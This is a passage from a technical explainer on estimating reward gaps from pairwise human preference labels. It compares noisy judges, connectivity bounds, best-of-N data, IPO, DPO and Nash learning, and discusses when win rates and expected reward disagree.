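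The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual answers. Each label restricts the answer's reward to part of the scale, so it gives some information about the reward's size. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, but those benchmarks again test the order of answers.

### Judges who make more mistakes

A developer who can collect only binary choices can still make upsets more common by asking less careful judges. Suppose a judge has $s$ times as much noise as the standard one, so that the better answer wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta/s)$. The labels measure $\Delta/s$, and multiplying by $s$ recovers the gap. With $n$ labels, the variance is

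$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\kappa\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right), \qquad \kappa(g) = 2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}.$$

At a gap of 10, the standard judge gives a variance of about 22,000/n. A judge with four times the noise makes upsets as common as they would normally be at a gap of 2.5, and the variance falls to 228/n. A chain with four equal links has the same variance because the two formulas are the same. The best noise factor is therefore about Δ/2.4, and with it the number of labels needed grows with the square of the gap. A noisy judge is a poor choice for close pairs. At a gap of 1, the judge with four times the noise needs about 13 times as many labels as the standard one.

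The noise must affect the judge's perception of the gap, because flipping finished labels at random would only hide the genuine upsets. Giving people less time might add noise of this kind. In the drift-diffusion model, lowering the barrier to a quarter of its height has the same effect on choices as multiplying the noise by four.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) studied this idea in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, using simulated judges whose noise levels the learner knew. For each pair of restaurants, their algorithm chose the judge whose answer would most improve the reward estimate on average. After 100 comparisons, its estimate was more accurate than that of a learner that always used the most careful judge. It started with careful judges, who quickly show which restaurant is better, and moved to noisier ones to measure by how much. The simulated reward gap between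 two restaurants could be as large as 190 for a judge with the usual noise, so careful judges would almost never have made a mistake on many pairs.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2023) adds costs and lets the learner decide when to ask. In its example, a system that recommends conferences to a student can ask three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. One professor answers at random, one is extremely noisy and one is almost perfect. The system needs to know how much more relevant one kind of paper is than another, which it can't learn from the near-perfect professor's choices.

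Their algorithm earned more reward than the alternatives, but this is weak evidence that noisy judges are useful. The noisy professor picks the better of two papers 3 points apart only 50.75 per cent of the time. Even with 1,000 answers, the length of a whole run, an estimate of that difference would have a standard error of about 6 points. The algorithm probably gained mostly by asking the near-perfect professor to compare papers, while the main competing method could consult only the noisy one.

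### Finding out how noisy a judge is

An error in the noise factor causes the same percentage error in the estimated gap. If the developer believes a judge has 4.4 times the standard noise when the true figure is 4, a gap of 10 is estimated as 11, and more labels from that judge will not correct the error.

Freedman and colleagues show how to compare judges by asking them about the same pair. Whatever the gap, a judge's log-odds are inversely proportional to their noise level, so a judge with four times the noise has a quarter of the log-odds. The developer can't work out the absolute noise level without knowing the gap, but the ratio is enough to express everything in the standard judge's units. The pair has to be close enough for the careful judge to make mistakes too. With a gap of about 4, the developer needs roughly 860 labels from each judge to learn a ratio of four to within 10 per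 cent. The noisy judge needs about as many labels to measure a gap of 10, but the developer can reuse the ratio for other pairs.

Freedman and colleagues tested their procedure on two simulated judges with rationality (the inverse of noise) of 0.01 and 1, and report a mean squared error of 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is 25 times the noisier judge's rationality, although they call the result accurate. A developer would have to divide by that judge's rationality to work out a reward gap from its choices.

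Real judges may also violate Barnett and colleagues' assumption that each judge has a constant noise level, which makes mistakes rarer as the gap grows. Suppose a judge has standard noise but answers at random 15 per cent of the time. At a gap of 10, this judge picks the better answer about 92 per cent of the time, just like a judge with four times the noise. At a gap of 5, it still does so about 92 per cent of the time. A developer who mistook it for the noisier judge and multiplied its log-odds by four would estimate both gaps as roughly 10. The developer could detect the problem by checking the judge on several pairs with known, moderate gaps, because its log-odds would stop rising in proportion to the gap.

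## Learning rankings or win rates instead of reward sizes

Large reward gaps don't make it harder to rank two answers or to predict how often one beats the other, so several methods avoid the exponential growth in error by learning only rankings or win rates. This is a drawback when a decision depends on how much better one answer is than another.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues measure a reward model by how often it ranks two test answers in the same order as the true reward. Their analysis starts from the fact that an estimate of the reward gap between two answers has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true gap. An estimate of 1 for a gap of 10 is off by 9 but still ranks the answers correctly. If the true gap is 0.5, an error of 0.6 can reverse the order.

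The size of the errors depends on which answers the dataset compares. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity,

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test answers}}(f-g)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could learn, and the variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged. If λ is small, two reward functions can nearly agree on every training pair and still disagree about the test answers. When every item has its own reward, λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which Shah and colleagues also use.

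With high probability, the accuracy is at least

$$\Pr\big(|\Delta| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

for any threshold $k$. The first term is the share of test pairs whose true gap is at least $k$, and the second limits how many of those the model ranks wrongly. $D$ is a constant, and $C_n$ depends on the flexibility of the model and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

Doubling every reward allows $k$ to double, which on its own would tighten the bound. But it also increases $C_n$, which contains the factor κ because the proof, like Zhu and colleagues', relies on the sigmoid's smallest slope. If the training pairs stay the same and all rewards grow together, the second term is smallest when the largest gap is between about 1.5 and 2, and several hundred times larger when that gap is 10.

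When raters compare two answers directly, the exponential growth is an artifact of the proof. If the true reward gap is 10 and the model estimates 25, it still ranks the answers correctly, but the bound counts this as a possible mistake because the error of 15 exceeds the gap. Unanimous labels cause this kind of overestimate. The growth can be real when the model must rank two good answers that were each compared only with a much weaker one.

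In one synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores of 16 items with evenly spaced scores in the same order, which raised accuracy, especially in small datasets. This widened the smallest gaps, but no gap exceeded 2. In another experiment, they multiplied all the true scores by a constant. Larger constants widened the gaps but lowered connectivity. Changing the mix of losing answers to improve connectivity raised accuracy when the constant was larger, but not when it was small, because the gaps were too narrow.

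They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, treating another reward model's ordering as correct. Each model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 network.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
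| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than the two safety datasets, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its better connectivity. The models rank answers fairly well, but their margins are probably not believable as reward sizes. If the margins are in log-odds, a margin of 11 means that the model gives the winner a 99.998 per cent probability, which is far too high for a model that is right 82 per cent of the time. A linear layer with thousands of weights can come close to separating 10,000 pairs, and the fitted gaps then grow until something stops them.

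### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers often create large reward gaps on purpose. They generate $N$ answers to a prompt, pick the best as the winner, and use either the worst answer or a random one of the rest as the loser. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs.

The calculation is simplest if the loser is a separate random answer. Let $F$ be an answer's quality percentile among the answers that the language model generates. If no single answer is very common, the fitted gap between two answers is about

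$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y_1)}{F(y_2)}.$$

The gap between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.6 when $N$ is 2 and 8.8 when $N$ is 16. The answers and the judge's opinion of them are the same in both cases, so the size of the gap depends on how the developer collected the data.

In the versions developers use, both answers come from the same set of $N$ and the better one always wins, so the labels contain no information about the size of any reward gap. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitted gaps grow without limit unless something restricts the reward model.

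Increasing $N$ also narrows the range of comparisons, because the winner is nearly always one of the very best answers. The data rarely compare two middling answers, and the comparison graph approaches a star around the best answer. Margins grow in proportion to $N$, while connectivity can shrink exponentially. The accuracy theorem also assumes all rewards lie within a fixed bound $B$, but $B$ has to grow with $N$ to include the target reward. The factor κ, which the theorem treats as a constant, then grows exponentially in $N$.

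In a synthetic experiment, a large $N$ gave better accuracy with little data, but from 8,192 pairs onwards $N = 2$ did at least as well. On UltraFeedback prompts, $N = 16$ reached the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs as $N = 2$ did with 8,192, but required twice as many generated answers. $N = 2$ did not overtake $N = 16$ on these prompts as the dataset grew, possibly because the test pairs did not cover the whole range of answers.

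### An error that falls exponentially

*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2026) studies a learner that uses a fixed dataset to pick the best answer to each prompt. "Exponential" in the title describes how quickly the learner's mistakes disappear. The paper's algorithm, RL-LOW, calculates the win rate for every compared pair and clips it to the range allowed by the largest possible reward gap. It then converts the win rates into log-odds and estimates the reward gap between any two answers as a weighted sum of these log-odds, with weights chosen to keep the variance low.

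For large enough $n$, the expected loss of reward is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n}{C\,H}\Big), \qquad H = \max \frac{\gamma}{\Delta^2},$$

where the maximum is over all answers that are not the best. Δ is the answer's gap to the best one, and γ measures how indirectly the data compare the two. With one pair of answers, $H$ is $1/\Delta^2$, so a larger gap makes the problem easier. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound with the same form and conclude that the rate is optimal.

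Chen and Tan's "universal" constants depend on the limit $R$ on rewards, as a footnote explains. In the appendix, the constant for the variance of the estimated log-odds grows like $e^{4R}$, and half of that exponent comes from a loose estimate of how steeply log-odds change with the win rate. The constant $C$ in the lower bound shrinks like $e^{-R}$. The two bounds therefore match when $R$ is fixed, but the exponents in them may differ by a factor on the order of $e^{5R}$.

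For two answers compared directly, the true rate is easy to find. If the learner picks the answer with more wins, its chance of a mistake after $n$ labels is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\cosh(\Delta/2)}\right)^{n}.$$

Each label divides this limit by 1.13 at a gap of 1, by 6 at a gap of 5 and by 74 at a gap of 10. Large gaps help, as intuition suggests, but the factor of $e^{4R}$ hides this. Chen and Tan's simulations don't show the effect of $R$, because no answer was more than 0.5 points worse than the best. In these simulations, RL-LOW did worse than Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method on small datasets, but better with more than about 150 labels.

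### A finite target for unanimous labels

Some methods train the policy on win probabilities directly. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of producing answer $y_1$ instead of $y_2$:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If $y_1$ wins every comparison, the DPO loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Its slope in $h$ is $-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta h))$, which is negative for every finite $h$, so increasing $h$ always reduces the loss, whatever the value of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 10 lowers the $h$ needed for a fitted gap of 5 from 50 to 0.5, but increasing $h$ further still reduces the loss.

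Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to avoid this. It maximises the policy's probability of winning, minus the KL penalty, and its loss for a labelled pair is

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

with $y_1$ as the winner. Each win pulls $h$ towards $1/(2\beta)$ and each upset pulls it towards $-1/(2\beta)$. If $y_1$ wins with probability $p$, the best value is the average, $h = (p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. The table shows where $h$ settles with many labels on one pair and β at 0.1.

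| True gap | Win probability | $h$ under DPO | $h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 50 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 100 | 5.00 |
| Unanimous labels | 100% | infinite | 5 |

With 100 labels, the standard error of $h$ under IPO is at most 0.5 in this example, however large the gap. The error doesn't grow exponentially because IPO estimates only the win probability. SE-POPO's exploration bonus uses win probabilities for a similar reason.

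The drawback is that IPO treats reward gaps of 5 and 10 as nearly the same. In the earlier example with a one-in-a-million answer, the best policy under a KL penalty gave that answer 2 per cent of the time for a gap of 5 and 90 per cent for a gap of 8. Under IPO with a β of 0.036, the figures would be 47 and 52 per cent, and no other β would separate the two cases much better.

IPO also can't distinguish a near-tie from an obvious winner if each pair has only one label and shares nothing with other pairs, so it sets $h$ to 5 for both. A value of 5 is safer than an infinite one, but it doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

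### Nash learning

IPO scores a policy against a fixed opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, let the opponent adapt. They train a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

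which wins at least half the time against every other policy. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. Under the Bradley-Terry model and without a KL penalty, it always gives the answer with the highest reward, so only the order matters.

The preference model can also represent preferences that no reward can. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups of people of about equal size. Overall, people prefer the second answer to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each by about two to one. A small change in the size of the groups can change which answer a reward model scores highest, while the equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time.

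Their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the KL divergence of the policy from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound does not depend on $R$, because win rates always lie between 0 and 1. However, the theorem assumes that the preference model is already exact, so it doesn't cover the number of human labels needed to train one. A preference model may also need more data than a reward model, since 20 unrelated answers have 190 pairwise win rates but only 19 independent reward differences.

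Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. In their results, good policies look more alike when compared against a weak opponent. The table includes a policy trained by ordinary RLHF, the best version of Nash-MD, and a policy trained only to beat the starting model.

| Policy | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the RLHF policy |
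|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | 50% |
| Nash-MD | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Trained to beat the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |

RLHF wins slightly more often than Nash-MD against the starting model, but loses to Nash-MD about 60 per cent of the time when the two are compared directly. The policy trained against the weak opponent has a win rate against the starting model only 5 percentage points below RLHF's, but it loses to RLHF 85 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues warn against using the table to decide whether Nash learning or RLHF is better, because the two used different learned models and the researchers did not tune each method separately.

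### When win rate and expected reward disagree

Suppose a developer has to choose between two finished policies. The safe one always gives answers with a reward of 0. The risky one gives slightly better answers 95 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0.5, and very bad answers the other 5 per cent.

| Reward of the very bad answer | Risky policy's win rate | Risky policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|
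| −5 | 59.2% | +0.23 |
| −15 | 59.1% | −0.28 |

The risky policy has the higher win rate in both cases, and making the bad answer worse hardly changes this rate, because every loss counts the same. The safe policy has the higher average reward if the bad answer's reward is below −9.5. IPO and Nash learning would both choose the risky policy here if these were the only two options. Munos and colleagues point out that maximising reward and maximising preference can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

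Learning rewards instead of win rates makes the right choice possible but does not guarantee it, because the choice depends on the estimate of that one large gap. A developer who compares the bad answer directly with a safe one would need about 40,000 unanimous labels to be confident that the gap is at least 9.5. With 100 unanimous labels, the estimate with Firth's correction is only 5.3, and the developer would choose the risky policy even when comparing by reward.

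### Which uses need reward sizes

| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers | Order |
| Testing a reward model on held-out pairs | Order |
| IPO, Nash learning, win rate against a baseline | Win probabilities |
| Maximising reward with a KL penalty | Gap sizes |
| Averaging reward over prompts or uncertain outcomes | Gap sizes |
| Adding up several rewards | Gap sizes on a common scale |

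With a KL penalty, errors in estimating a large reward gap matter mainly when the reference policy rarely gives the better answer. Averages over prompts work like the example above. A policy change that improves nine answers by 1 point each and makes a tenth answer worse is worthwhile if the tenth loses 8 points and harmful if it loses 10.

Rewards are often summed because developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Suppose one answer is more helpful by 4 points, and the other won all 100 comparisons on safety. With Firth's correction, the estimated safety gap is 5.3 points, so the safer answer has the higher total. With a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 3.4 points, so the more helpful answer has the higher total. The choice of regularisation changes which answer has the higher total, even though both reward models correctly rank the answers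 on the quality they were trained to measure.

### Whether very large gaps mean anything

A defender of rankings and win rates can reply that the labels never really contained the lost information. Once raters are almost unanimous, the labels no longer show the shape of the choice curve, so a reward of −15 instead of −5 comes largely from assuming that the sigmoid still holds. Assuming a different kind of noise would give very different reward sizes for the same win rate. The best-of-N result supports this reply, because the fitted gap there grew from 0.6 to 8.8 although the judge's opinion of the answers did not change.

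Pukdee and colleagues also report in their first paper that more data does not remove the error if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In a simulation that broke the model's assumptions, the predicted win probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the assumptions held.

The reply is strong for gaps that developers estimate from direct comparisons alone. It is weaker when a chain of close comparisons links the two answers, because people express a real preference at every step, and developers can check whether the steps add up by comparing answers two steps apart. But even an accurate log-odds gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much harm a bad answer does. Raters may reject a misspelt answer as unanimously as one that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug.

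If the developer needs to know how much worse an answer is, it may be better to ask people about the trade-off itself. In the risky-policy example, raters could compare 20 safe answers with a set of 19 slightly better answers and one very bad one. If they judged each set by its total reward, with the usual noise, they would choose the safe set 99.6 per cent of the time when the bad answer has a reward of −15, but only 1.1 per cent of the time when it has a reward of −5. A handful of labels would be enough to tell these cases apart. In practice, people might miss the bad answer among 20 or might not add up rewards in this way, but they would at least be judging the trade-off that the developer has to decide on.
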